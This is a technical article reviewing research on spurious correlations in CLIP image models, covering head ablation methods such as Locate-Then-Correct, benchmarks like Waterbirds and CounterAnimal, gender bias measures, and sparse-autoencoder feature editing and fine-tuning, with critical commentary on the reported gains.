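A bird photographed on water is probably a waterbird, so a model trained on web images can do well by associating water with waterbirds. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a label and an irrelevant property. The background can outweigh the object in CLIP's image embedding, as a written word can.

The standard test is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019. Its images combine photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with water and land backgrounds from another collection, which gives four groups. CLIP has to choose between "waterbird" and "landbird" for each image. The background doesn't match the bird in half of the 5,794 test images.

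Average accuracy hides the problem, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. Yeo and colleagues found that a ViT-B/16 model averaged 72.1 per cent but scored 49.7 per cent on its worst group, no better than guessing.

Baselines differ a good deal between studies, so gains can only be compared within one study. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports 70.1 per cent accuracy for OpenAI's original CLIP on its worst group, waterbirds on land. The worst group for the ViT-L/14 model that Gandelsman and colleagues tested was landbirds on water, at 47.7 per cent.

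### Removing heads by their descriptions

TextSpan, the algorithm that gives each attention head a list of phrases, can be used to look for the cause directly. For example, the list for one head in layer 22 of ViT-L/14 begins with "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Urban subway station". Gandelsman and colleagues read the lists for the late heads, manually selected the heads whose lists described places, and mean-ablated their direct contributions. They used no Waterbirds images to choose the heads.

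The table shows ViT-L/14's accuracy in per cent before and after.

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 |
| Landbirds | 47.7 → 72.9 | 94.8 → 94.9 |

Accuracy rose by 25 points for landbirds on water and by 12 points for waterbirds on land, but barely changed when the background matched the bird. These results are consistent with the heads carrying background information that the model did not need.

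As a control, the team removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result. For ViT-L/14, this raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7 to 57.7 per cent. Removing the chosen heads gave a result 15 points higher, but the full 25-point gain overstates how much the descriptions contributed. For ViT-B/16, accuracy rose from 45.6 per cent to 52.3 with the best random removal and to 57.5 with the chosen heads removed.

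The largest model, ViT-H/14, improved only from 37.2 to 43.3 per cent. It classified waterbirds poorly even on water, getting only 69.8 per cent right, and removing the location heads lowered that to 62.3 per cent. A matching background helps CLIP, so removing background information can reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### Locate-Then-Correct

Choosing heads by hand is slow, and two people may interpret the same list of phrases differently. Yeo and colleagues choose them by calculation instead, using a method called Locate-Then-Correct. It starts from the head score introduced earlier, $V^{l,h}$, which measures how far head $h$ of layer $l$ favours one class caption over the other. It then compares two sets of images with mismatched backgrounds, those that CLIP misclassifies ($NW$) and those that it classifies correctly ($NC$). The idea is that background heads have more influence on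 the prediction in the first set and bird heads have more in the second.

1. For each image, find the head with the highest score. Averaging over a set $G$ gives the share of its images on which each head comes top:

$$\bar V^{\,l,h}_{G}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{I\in G}\mathbb{1}\Bigl[(l,h)=\arg\max_{(l',h')}V^{\,l',h'}(I)\Bigr].$$

2. Call a head spurious if it comes top more often on misclassified images, by more than a threshold:

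$$\bar V^{\,l,h}_{NW}-\bar V^{\,l,h}_{NC}>\gamma,\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of heads that come top on at least one image. Reversing the subtraction finds the class heads.

3. Mean-ablate the spurious heads.
4. Strengthen the class heads by projection, as described below.

Suppose a background head ranks first on 60 per cent of the misclassified images and 20 per cent of the others, while a bird head ranks first on 10 and 50 per cent respectively. The differences are +0.4 and −0.4, so the method removes the background head and strengthens the bird head.

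The paper is inconsistent about which class the score should favour. In one passage it is the class CLIP chose, and in another it is the right class over the wrong one. Step 1 makes most sense with the chosen class, because on a misclassified image the head that most favours the right class would usually be a bird head, the opposite of what that step is meant to find.

For the last step, the team asked GPT-4o to list visual differences between the two classes. Each difference gives two phrases, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a direction between them:

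$$u=\frac{M_{\text{text}}(s_1)-M_{\text{text}}(s_2)}{\lVert M_{\text{text}}(s_1)-M_{\text{text}}(s_2)\rVert},\qquad c^{\,l,h}\leftarrow c^{\,l,h}+\frac{\langle c^{\,l,h},u\rangle}{\langle u,u\rangle}\,u.$$

This doubles the part of the head's contribution that lies along $u$. A head that leans towards "waterbird" by 0.03 along this direction leans by 0.06 afterwards, and a head that leans the other way by 0.03 does so by 0.06. The same operation applies to every image, so it needs no labels at test time, but it strengthens a head's mistakes along with its correct signals. It therefore matters which heads receive it. (Oddly, the paper's own example of a pair of phrases is "water background" and "land background", which is the very feature the method should be suppressing.)

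### Results on Waterbirds

Yeo and colleagues compared their method with TextSpan and with two earlier methods that project a whole embedding instead of single heads. Ortho-Cali (Chuang and colleagues, 2023) changes the text embeddings, using a projection that brings together captions that name the same class with different backgrounds. RoboShot (Adila and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to list helpful and harmful concepts, then strengthens the helpful directions in the image embedding and removes the harmful ones.

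The table gives worst-group accuracy and then average accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 49.7 / 72.1 | 44.5 / 72.3 | 50.3 / 69.5 |
| TextSpan | 62.3 / 76.7 | 61.8 / 78.5 | 58.7 / 71.5 |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1 / 73.3 | 73.3 / 78.6 | 18.1 / 41.9 |
| RoboShot | 57.5 / 63.0 | 70.5 / 79.0 | 60.7 / 71.6 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 73.3 / 74.6 | 74.6 / 84.1 | 71.3 / 74.9 |

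Locate-Then-Correct gained 21 to 30 points over unmodified CLIP on the worst group. Its lead over the best rival was much smaller, at 5 points on ViT-B/16, 1 on ViT-L/14 and 11 on ViT-H/14. The abstract's claim of a gain of more than 50 per cent over methods without training is a misleading summary of these results. The lead on ViT-H/14 also depends on GPT-4o's phrases. Across three sets of phrases, Locate-Then-Correct averaged 66.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 5.5, and RoboShot averaged 59.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 6.2.

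A breakdown of worst-group accuracy shows where the gains come from.

| Change to CLIP | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Remove spurious heads only | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Strengthen class heads only | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |
| Strengthen the whole embedding | 45.6 | 45.2 | 42.8 |

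In ViT-L/14, ablation alone gains only 7 points, while strengthening the class heads gains 28. The gain from ablation may be small because the method removes just one head from that model, whereas a person reading TextSpan's lists removes every head that describes places. When a model fails because an unwanted signal outweighs a useful one, strengthening the useful signal can therefore work better than removing the unwanted one.

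The last row is the best evidence that the choice of heads matters. Applying the same phrases to the whole image embedding gave no real gain and made two of the three models worse, presumably because the embedding's components along the phrases' directions also reflect the background.

The random-head control also supports this, since it made every model worse. But it strengthens random heads as well as removing others. Strengthening a random head can amplify the background, so the poor results may come from that step and be weak evidence about which heads are best to remove. When Gandelsman and colleagues only removed random heads, the best random selections helped in two of three models.

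### The price in labels

To find its heads, Locate-Then-Correct needs a sample of images labelled with both class and background. For Waterbirds, this sample has 4,795 images, only 240 of which have mismatched backgrounds. TextSpan's lower scores are less of a weakness than they appear, because it needs no such sample.

These labels matter most for the smallest model, ViT-B/16. When Yeo and colleagues ignored the groups and compared all misclassified images with all correctly classified ones, its worst-group accuracy fell from 73.3 to 15 per cent because the method misclassified spurious heads as class heads and strengthened them. The change barely affected ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14.

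Using CLIP's own predictions of the backgrounds takes less work than labelling them. With these predictions, worst-group accuracy was 75.5 per cent for ViT-L/14 and 73.7 per cent for ViT-H/14, both slightly better than with the true labels. For ViT-B/16 it was only 61.8 per cent, about the same as with TextSpan.

Someone with labelled images could also train a classifier on CLIP's embeddings. A small two-layer network trained in the ordinary way averaged 78.5 per cent with ViT-B/16 but scored 35.2 per cent on the worst group, because it learned the correlation between birds and backgrounds in its training data. Methods that correct for this do much better on the worst group. Across the three models, contrastive adapters, which add a small trained network to CLIP, scored 83 to 88 per cent, and Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to hard examples, scored 72 to 86 per cent.

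All the contrastive adapter results beat Locate-Then-Correct used alone, by 9 to 16 points. Adding the head edits to a classifier trained with Just Train Twice did best, at 86 to 90 per cent. The edits are therefore useful even when training is an option.

### Knowing the background and being misled by it

A head whose descriptions mention lakes and farmland might help CLIP recognize that a picture shows a lake, or it might push the answer towards "waterbird" because of the lake. Only the second effect causes the error, and removing the first would lose information that is useful to someone searching for "a landbird on the ocean".

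Yeo and colleagues found evidence that the heads CLIP uses to recognize backgrounds differ from those that cause it to misclassify birds. They changed the task to classifying the background and looked for the heads that contributed most to correct answers. In ViT-B/16, the top one was head 6 of layer 11, whereas the head they had identified as causing bird misclassifications was head 10 of layer 10. Removing the background heads lowered accuracy on backgrounds much more steeply than removing the heads linked to bird errors. Removing the heads linked to bird errors also did little harm when CLIP had to name the bird and the background together.

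The team concludes that the second group of heads encodes the association between background and bird, and that removing the first group would erase knowledge of the background itself. TextSpan's phrases don't distinguish the two groups. In ViT-B/16, the lists for both heads are full of landscapes. In ViT-L/14, a person would pick the "Urban park greenery" head for removal, but that head encodes the background itself. The list for the association head begins with "An image with dogs" and "Majestic soaring birds".

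This explanation is plausible but not yet established. Removing a head that carries a weak copy of the background signal would also cause a smaller drop. A more direct test would keep the bird fixed, change the background, and check whether the head's contribution towards "waterbird" changes.

Heads may also be too coarse a unit, because one head can write several kinds of information into the embedding. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, divide each head further. They factorise the matrix that determines what a head copies,

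$$W_{VO}=U\Sigma V^{\top},$$

into up to 64 pairs of directions per head. Each column of $U$ is a direction the head reads, the matching column of $V$ is the direction it writes, and the number in $\Sigma$ gives the strength of the connection. They describe each written direction as a combination of a few concepts, then weaken the unwanted ones and leave the rest of the head alone. The method reads the weights directly and needs no images, so a biased image collection can't distort the descriptions. Somebody still has to judge which directions are spurious.

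### CounterAnimal and what its gap measures

The images in Waterbirds are composites, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test from real photographs, CounterAnimal, which they describe in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature site iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they then used a CLIP model (ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-400M) to find the backgrounds with the highest and lowest accuracy. Photographs with the highest-accuracy backgrounds form the easy set (7,174 photographs), and those with the lowest form the hard set (5,926). For polar bears, the model's accuracy was 97.6 per cent on snow and 70.9 per cent on grass.

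Every CLIP model tested did worse on the hard set, by 9 to 30 points. Larger models and carefully filtered training data reduced the drop, but more data alone did not. Models trained on ImageNet had smaller drops than CLIP models. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because the team chose the photographs based on one CLIP model's errors, which other CLIP models are likely to share.

Yeo and colleagues tested whether the spurious heads found on Waterbirds also cause errors here. Locate-Then-Correct raised accuracy on the hard set from 54.8 to 55.2 per cent with ViT-B/16, from 66.1 to 66.3 with ViT-L/14 and from 72.7 to 73.8 with ViT-H/14. The ViT-B/16 gain is about 24 photographs. TextSpan, Ortho-Cali and RoboShot all lowered accuracy on all three models.

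One possible reason is that few of the errors come from the background. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal one by one. Their method groups an image's patches into clusters with similar embeddings, then blocks the model's attention to one cluster at a time in every layer. The importance of cluster $k$ is the resulting fall in cosine similarity with the caption,

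$$\Delta s_k=\cos(x,t)-\cos(\hat x_k,t),$$

where $\hat x_k$ is the image embedding without that cluster. This yields a map of the regions behind CLIP's answer. If the map for a wrong answer overlaps mostly with the background, the team counts the error as background-driven. For the other errors, GPT-4o judges whether CLIP merely confused two similar classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easy photographs and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones. The background accounted for only 6.2 per cent of the errors in the easy set and 7.3 per cent in the hard set, while confusion between similar classes accounted for about 60 per cent overall. Background errors affected 2.0 per cent of all easy photographs and 3.4 per cent of all hard ones, which explains about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the sets. Agarwal and colleagues argue that much of the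 rest comes from differences in pose, viewpoint and animal size. Flamingos, for example, hold different poses in the two sets.

This counting method probably misses some of the background's influence. Suppose CLIP scores two similar kinds of bear almost equally, and grass in the background raises the wrong one's score above the right one's. The map may still cover mostly the bear, and GPT-4o would call the error a confusion of similar classes, which is accurate but leaves out the effect of the grass.

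The team's new benchmark, COVAR, suggests that this happens. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to place each object in 20 settings. Accuracy for ViT-B/16 fell by 24 points on average, and by more than 50 for some classes. Yet their method attributed only 15.6 per cent of the errors on these images to the background, even though the background was what they had changed. The editing may have made some objects harder to recognise, but in a user study in the 2026 supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*, people rated how well it preserved the objects at 4.86 out of 5.

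COVAR also varies the objects themselves, for a total of 396,000 images. Changing the viewpoint cut ViT-B/16's accuracy from 52 to 26 per cent but barely changed the share of background-driven errors. Changing the object's size cut accuracy to 25 per cent and doubled the share of background-driven errors to 34 per cent. Newer encoders make these errors too. When only the background varied, the largest SigLIP 2 model in the study was more accurate than OpenAI's ViT-L/14 (63 per cent against 57) but made background-driven errors on about 9 per cent of the images, against 7 per cent for ViT-L/14.

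Researchers still use CounterAnimal to measure reliance on backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026) trains on animals in their usual surroundings and tests on them in unusual ones, while *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses pairs of similar animals, each shown on a single background in training. A drop in accuracy on such tests may partly reflect differences in pose and size. For the same reason, Locate-Then-Correct's tiny gain is hard to interpret. The heads from Waterbirds may not be the right ones for other animals, or there may have been little reliance on backgrounds to correct.

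### Gender and occupation

Gender can mislead CLIP as a background does. GenderBias-VL is a set of generated images of people at work, with men and women in each of 177 occupations. CLIP has to choose between the right occupation and one associated with the other gender, such as "pilot" and "flight attendant". The bias score is the average gap in accuracy between the two genders,

$$\text{Bias}=\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\bigl|\mathrm{Acc}(o\mid\text{male})-\mathrm{Acc}(o\mid\text{female})\bigr|,$$

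over a set of occupations $O$. Yeo and colleagues chose the heads using 25 occupations and tested on the other 152. They found the largest gaps in jobs held mostly by men, including lawyer, chief executive and security guard.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 16.3 / 74.0 | 12.9 / 54.7 | 15.2 / 67.7 |
| TextSpan | 11.0 / 42.2 | 10.2 / 42.7 | 12.7 / 57.8 |
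| Ortho-Cali | 10.2 / 36.2 | 9.2 / 29.7 | 9.4 / 32.5 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 9.4 / 10.0 | 9.8 / 18.0 | 10.1 / 27.4 |
| Same edits, random heads | 12.2 / 30.5 | 14.6 / 35.3 | 15.0 / 33.4 |

The first number in each cell is the gap over all occupations, in percentage points, and the second is the gap for the ten occupations where the unmodified model was most biased. Locate-Then-Correct and Ortho-Cali do about equally well over all occupations, but Locate-Then-Correct does clearly better on those ten.

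The result for the ten worst occupations needs caution because editing random heads also cut their gap in ViT-B/16, from 74.0 to 30.5 points. The team picked these occupations for their extreme gaps, so almost any disturbance to the model is likely to shrink those gaps. Across all occupations, editing random heads narrowed the gap in ViT-B/16, widened it in ViT-L/14 and hardly changed it in ViT-H/14. Editing the chosen heads worked better in every case, but by less than a comparison with unmodified CLIP suggests. The score also ignores overall accuracy, so a model that did equally badly on men and women would get a perfect 0.

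A further test used FairFace, a collection of photographs of faces. CLIP ranked 10,954 of them by similarity to captions such as "A photo of a smart person" or "A photo of an evil person", and the team checked the top 1,000 for imbalance. With $r_g$ for the share of gender $g$ among these, the measure is

$$\text{MaxSkew}=\max_g\,\log\frac{r_g}{1/2},$$

multiplied by 100. An even split scores 0, and a score of 31 means that about 68 per cent of the faces have the same gender. There are no right classes to strengthen here, so the team only removed the gender heads they had found on GenderBias-VL. The average score fell from 31.3 to 16.8 for ViT-B/16, from 30.1 to 26.2 for ViT-L/14 and from 13.3 to 12.0 for ViT-H/14. TextSpan gave identical scores on the first two models, so the automatic method probably found much the same heads as a person would.

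Unlike with backgrounds, the team found no separation between the heads that encode gender and those that encode its association with the class. Removing these heads is therefore likely to make CLIP worse at searches that specify gender, such as "a female firefighter".

### Heads that help accuracy and carry bias

CLIP tends to depend most on the heads that are easiest to describe. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) scored each late head by how many of its top five TextSpan phrases fit a single label, counting a phrase only if three language models all agreed. They then disabled the heads that scored five.

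Disabling the ten high-scoring heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 68 to 52 per cent. Disabling the heads with a score of 0 or 1 lowered it only to 65 per cent, but there were just four of these. Disabling equal numbers of random heads also did less damage than disabling the high-scoring ones. Removing only the location heads cut accuracy at naming the country where a photograph was taken from 23 to 14 per cent. The kind of head that causes CLIP's errors on Waterbirds may also help it recognise where photographs were taken.

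Madasu and colleagues also report that disabling the high-scoring heads reduces social bias, and they call the combination a paradox. They had CLIP match FairFace photographs with captions for 104 occupations and measured MaxSkew for race and gender. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the race score fell from 64.6 to 55.6 and the gender score fell from 40.2 to 38.2.

The evidence that these heads cause the bias is weak. Across six models, the gender score on FairFace fell by only 0.1 to 3.9. The race score rose slightly in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and on a second dataset, SocialCounterfactuals, the gender score for ViT-B/16 rose from 0.8 to 2.0. The bias results also lack the random-head control that the team used for accuracy. Damaging a model can make its rankings more random and so more balanced, as the results for random heads on GenderBias-VL suggest. Without that control, it isn't clear whether disabling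 these heads removes a stereotype or just makes CLIP worse at recognising occupations.

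## Sparse features used to explain, predict and correct errors

Sparse autoencoder features are smaller units than attention heads. A single feature may respond to a colour, a kind of animal or a watermark, and a researcher can change it without changing the others.

### Training, naming and editing features

To train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, a researcher runs unlabelled images through the frozen encoder and records the activations at one layer as training data. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) did this for the last layer of several CLIP models, using a dictionary of 30,000 features with at most 64 active for any one vector. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) did so for the layers of a ViT-B/32 model, expanding each vector of 768 numbers into 49,152 features.

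Sparse autoencoders can still activate many features at once. Joseph and colleagues trained some that cap the number of active features and others that only penalise activity. In the second kind, a single image patch typically activated 300 to 700 features, compared with 20 to 50 for a word in the language model GPT-2. A full account of one patch would therefore have to list hundreds of features.

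To name a feature, Dreyer and colleagues collect the images that activate it most and embed them with a second, smaller CLIP model. They average these embeddings into a vector $\bar x_j$ and compare it with the embedding $t$ of each label in a list of ImageNet class names:

$$s_j(t)=\cos(\bar x_j,t)-\cos(\bar x_j,t_{\text{empty}}).$$

The second term subtracts the similarity to an empty caption, and the label with the highest score becomes the feature's name. As with TextSpan, the method can return only names on the list, so the team looked for features that activate strongly but match no label well. In ViT-L/14, these included features for clip art, video-game graphics, US states and watermarks.

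Many features have no clear name. Of the 30,000 in ViT-L/14's dictionary, 17,455 were active often enough to assess, and for most of those the top images did not look much alike. Features that fired more strongly tended to be clearer (correlation 0.75). Even a clear name is weak evidence by itself, since an autoencoder can find plausible features in an untrained network.

Editing a feature is simple arithmetic. The autoencoder writes an activation vector as

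$$x=\sum_i a_i v_i+b+\varepsilon,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ its direction, $b$ a constant and $\varepsilon$ the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. To set feature $j$ to a new strength $s$, a researcher replaces $x$ with

$$x'=x+(s-a_j)\,v_j$$

and lets the rest of CLIP run as usual. Setting $s=0$ removes the feature, and a value above $a_j$ strengthens it. This version keeps $\varepsilon$. Some methods rebuild the vector from the edited features alone, which is simpler but throws $\varepsilon$ away.

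### How much a feature contributes to a score

The quickest way to guess what a feature does to CLIP's answer is to compare its direction with a caption's embedding, a technique called the Logit Lens. It gives the same number for every image, whether the feature is strongly active or barely present. Dreyer and colleagues instead estimate how much the score for a particular image would fall if the feature were absent. They multiply the activation by the slope of the score:

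$$R_j=a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j},\qquad y=\cos(x,t).$$

If one ignores the rescaling and projection after the last layer and gives each $v_j$ length 1, this becomes

$$R_j=\frac{a_j}{\lVert x\rVert}\bigl[\cos(v_j,t)-y\,\cos(v_j,x)\bigr].$$

The first term in the brackets is the Logit Lens score. The second corrects for the embedding's length, because a strong feature also increases that length and cosine similarity divides by it.

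Suppose an embedding has length 10 and a similarity of 0.25 to the caption. Feature A has a cosine of 0.30 with the caption and an activation of 0.1, while feature B has a cosine of 0.15 and an activation of 2. If the features are at right angles to each other, the formula gives 0.003 for A and 0.02 for B. The Logit Lens ranks A first, although B contributes about seven times as much. The formula is a linear approximation, and actually removing B would lower the similarity by 0.025.

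To test the estimates, the team removed up to ten features from each image in order of importance and measured how much similarity to the correct caption remained. Lower scores are better, because removing important features should reduce similarity more. In ViT-L/14, the average over the removals was about 0.17 when features were ranked by attribution, 0.20 with the Logit Lens and more than 0.25 in random order. Multiplying the Logit Lens score by the activation did about as well as the full formula. The correction mattered more in the reverse test, which starts with no features and adds them back.

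Attribution has a weakness when used to rank features for a whole class. The team averaged attribution scores over sample images, and the Logit Lens ranked features better when those images came from random classes instead of the class in question.

### Unexpected reasons for wrong answers

Dreyer and colleagues used attribution to search for errors in ViT-B/16. For each ImageNet class, they recorded how much each feature usually contributes on images of that class. In images of other things that scored highly for the class name, they flagged any feature whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual level. After checking the flagged features by hand, they had 232 cases of four kinds.

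The table shows the number of cases and how two changes to the caption affect the AUC for telling real members of the class from the misleading images.

| Source of the error | Cases | Full class name | Full name and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with two meanings | 76 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound noun | 78 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Writing in the image | 21 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlation | 57 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

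Some errors occur because the user's caption is ambiguous, as with "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Others occur because the text encoder treats the words in a phrase separately, so "Egyptian cat" can raise the score of things that are Egyptian but not cats. These two kinds of error make up two-thirds of the cases and are mostly not caused by the image encoder. A fuller class name is easy to use and often helps, but it doesn't fix spurious correlations, where the caption is clear and the image contains a misleading cue.

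The counts don't measure how common such cases are in other CLIP models, because the search covered only ViT-B/16. When the team tested models from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14 on the cases it had found, larger models were consistently better at separating the right images from the misleading ones, but they still made errors of all four kinds. Searching a larger model might also reveal cases that ViT-B/16 doesn't have.

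Classifying with captions was less vulnerable to spurious correlations than using a linear classifier trained on the image embeddings, but it was worse with ambiguous words and writing. The test of spurious correlations included 50 cases that earlier researchers had identified in ImageNet, which probably biases it against classifiers trained on ImageNet images.

### A red tint in a melanoma classifier

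The same paper gives an example of using a single feature to repair a skin-cancer classifier. The team trained a linear classifier on WhyLesionCLIP's image embeddings to distinguish 3,629 images of melanoma from 4,000 of other skin lesions. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on WhyLesionCLIP's activations. Attribution showed that two of the most influential features responded to red or pink backgrounds, and that redness pushed the classifier towards labelling a lesion harmless.

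To test feature 2703, the red one, the team doubled the red channel of the test images, up to its maximum value. As expected from the feature, the classifier then classified more lesions of both kinds as harmless. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent, and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent.

For the repair, the team sorted non-melanoma images by the activation of feature 2703. They subtracted the average embedding of the least red images from that of the reddest, which gave a direction $u$. They then trained a new classifier on embeddings shifted by a random amount along it:

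$$x'=x+0.5\,(p-0.5)\,u,\qquad p\ \text{uniform between 0 and 1}.$$

Because the shifts are unrelated to the diagnosis, they make redness a less reliable clue, and the classifier learns to give it less weight. With the new classifier and the same unchanged CLIP, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points, compared with 20.6 before.

The autoencoder's main contribution was identifying redness without anyone having to suspect it in advance, which is an advantage over a linear probe. Someone who already suspected redness could sort the images by average colour or train on tinted copies, and the paper doesn't show that its repair works better than either.

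### Steering CLIP by suppressing features

Joseph and colleagues asked how many features can be used to control CLIP's output at all. They set one feature to a very high value, 150, at every position in the image, and recorded how the probabilities of 5,000 words changed. With $P_i(w)$ and $\tilde P_i(w)$ for the probability of word $w$ on image $i$ before and after the change, a feature's steerability is

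$$S=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i}\sum_{w}\bigl(\tilde P_i(w)-P_i(w)\bigr)^2.$$

A feature that moves nearly all the probability to one word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over ten words scores about 0.1. The team counted features above 0.1 as steerable. In layer 11, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they sampled (11 per cent) were steerable, and deeper layers generally had 10 to 15 per cent. About 100 were close to perfect, including one that made the model label every image "dragon". Features that scored lower may do nothing useful, may work only in combination, or may represent things missing from the word list.

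Single entries of the original vectors were steerable about as often as the features. The features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, 11 times as many as the original entries (about 50), because there are 64 times as many features.

To correct errors, the team suppressed groups of features linked to spurious cues. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, CLIP must recognise gender, and hair colour is the spurious cue. For a cue such as blond hair, the team set to zero every feature that was more active, by some threshold, on images with the cue than on images without it. They chose the threshold on validation images under two rules. Under the strict rule, they sought gains in both overall and worst-group accuracy, while under the relaxed rule they allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4 per cent.

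| Worst-group accuracy, per cent | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 77.8 | 22.4 |
| Features suppressed, strict rule | 81.1 | 24.6 |
| Features suppressed, relaxed rule | 86.7 | 36.6 |
| Random features, best result | 78.9 | 22.6 |
| Original entries, best result | 80.6 | 22.4 |

These are the best results over all layers and several autoencoders, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works. The random control's best result was selected in the same way and barely improved accuracy, which is good evidence that the chosen features matter. The gains under the strict rule are tiny, though. CelebA accuracies change in steps of 0.56 points, which suggests that the worst group has 180 images and that six more of them were classified correctly. On Waterbirds, even the relaxed result is worse than guessing. Yeo and colleagues gained 21 to 30 points on Waterbirds by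 editing attention heads, but they used other CLIP models.

Suppressing features worked better against typographic attacks. The team compared ImageNet-100 images with copies that had words added, and suppressed 495 features in the last layer, about 1 per cent of the dictionary. Accuracy rose from 66 to 72 per cent on RTA-100, from 63 to 67 on PAINT and from 54 to 79 on Disentangling, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by 0.7 points. Defense-Prefix, which changes only the captions, scored 73, 66 and 83 per cent. The paper's claim to beat the state of the art depends on its one-point lead on PAINT, which amounts to about one photograph. Combining the two methods is more promising, as it raised accuracy on Disentangling to 88 per cent and matched the better method on the other two datasets.

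All of the methods above need labels for the cue. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes steering the class token without labels, using a separate autoencoder for each dataset. Steering improved the accuracy of ViT-L/14 on all three datasets tested, but by less than it did for ViT-B/16.

### Fine-tuning without losing old features

Unlike suppression, fine-tuning changes CLIP's weights, which often has drawbacks. For example, training CLIP on ImageNet raises its accuracy there but can lower it on sketches, artistic renderings and unusually difficult photographs of the same classes. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this loss of accuracy by restricting which features training can change.

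They first train an autoencoder on the original model's image embeddings and freeze it. Let $\Delta r$ be the change in an image's embedding since fine-tuning began, $\Delta s$ the change in its features, and $W_d$ the matrix of feature directions. Their method, SAE-FT, adds two penalties to the usual classification loss:

$$\lambda_1\lVert\Delta r-W_d\,\Delta s\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}(1-m_k)\,|s_k|.$$

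The first penalises any change that the dictionary cannot express. In the second, $s_k$ is the new activation of feature $k$ out of $p$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the feature was already active on that image in the original model. The second therefore penalises activating new features but not turning existing ones up or down. In one example, CLIP had labelled a pirate ship a schooner. After SAE-FT, the "schooner" feature was still active, but the "pirate ship" feature was more active.

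The table shows accuracy in per cent for ViT-B/16. The last column averages four altered or harder versions of ImageNet.

| Method | ImageNet | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| WiSE-FT (averages old and new weights) | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| StarFT (also trains the text encoder) | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Penalty on the squared change in the embedding | 82.8 | 64.5 |
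| Penalty based on principal components | 82.6 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 |

SAE-FT gains 5.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning on the altered versions. Two other penalties come within 0.1 points of it, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. One simply penalizes how far the embeddings move and needs no autoencoder. The other uses principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Almost all the benefit comes from keeping the embeddings near their old positions, and Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the extra gain from SAE-FT is marginal.

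The evidence for using the features is stronger on tasks where CLIP starts out weak. On photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations, SAE-FT reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false detections) of 38.1, compared with 34.7 for the plain penalty, though its score varied by 1.6 between runs. It also preserved 78 per cent of the original active features, compared with 67 per cent for the plain penalty, and the remaining changes are easier to inspect. But the method is sensitive to its dictionary. Allowing 32 active features instead of 16, without retuning the penalties, cut accuracy on the artistic renderings from 78.5 to 72.0 per cent.

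With SigLIP 2, SAE-FT averaged 73.0 per cent on the altered versions and WiSE-FT averaged 72.8 per cent, so the results are not limited to the original CLIP.

### Predicting when CLIP's label is wrong

Detecting an error may be useful even when it can't be corrected. In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) use sparse features to assess CLIP's zero-shot label for an image. Their system assigns each case to one of four categories: the label is correct, wrong on an ordinary image, wrong on a corrupted image (with noise or blur, for example), or wrong because of a deliberate attack. The system doesn't provide the correct label.

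The features come from the encoder's second-to-last layer. FailSAE averages each feature over all the image's tokens, keeps the 300 highest values and passes them to a five-layer network that chooses the category. Training has three stages:

1. Train the autoencoder on ImageNet to rebuild CLIP's activations, with no information about errors.
2. Freeze the autoencoder and train the five-layer network on 5 per cent of the labelled examples of right and wrong answers.
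3. Train both together on another 5 per cent, using the sum of the reconstruction and classification losses, so that the features themselves become more useful for spotting errors.

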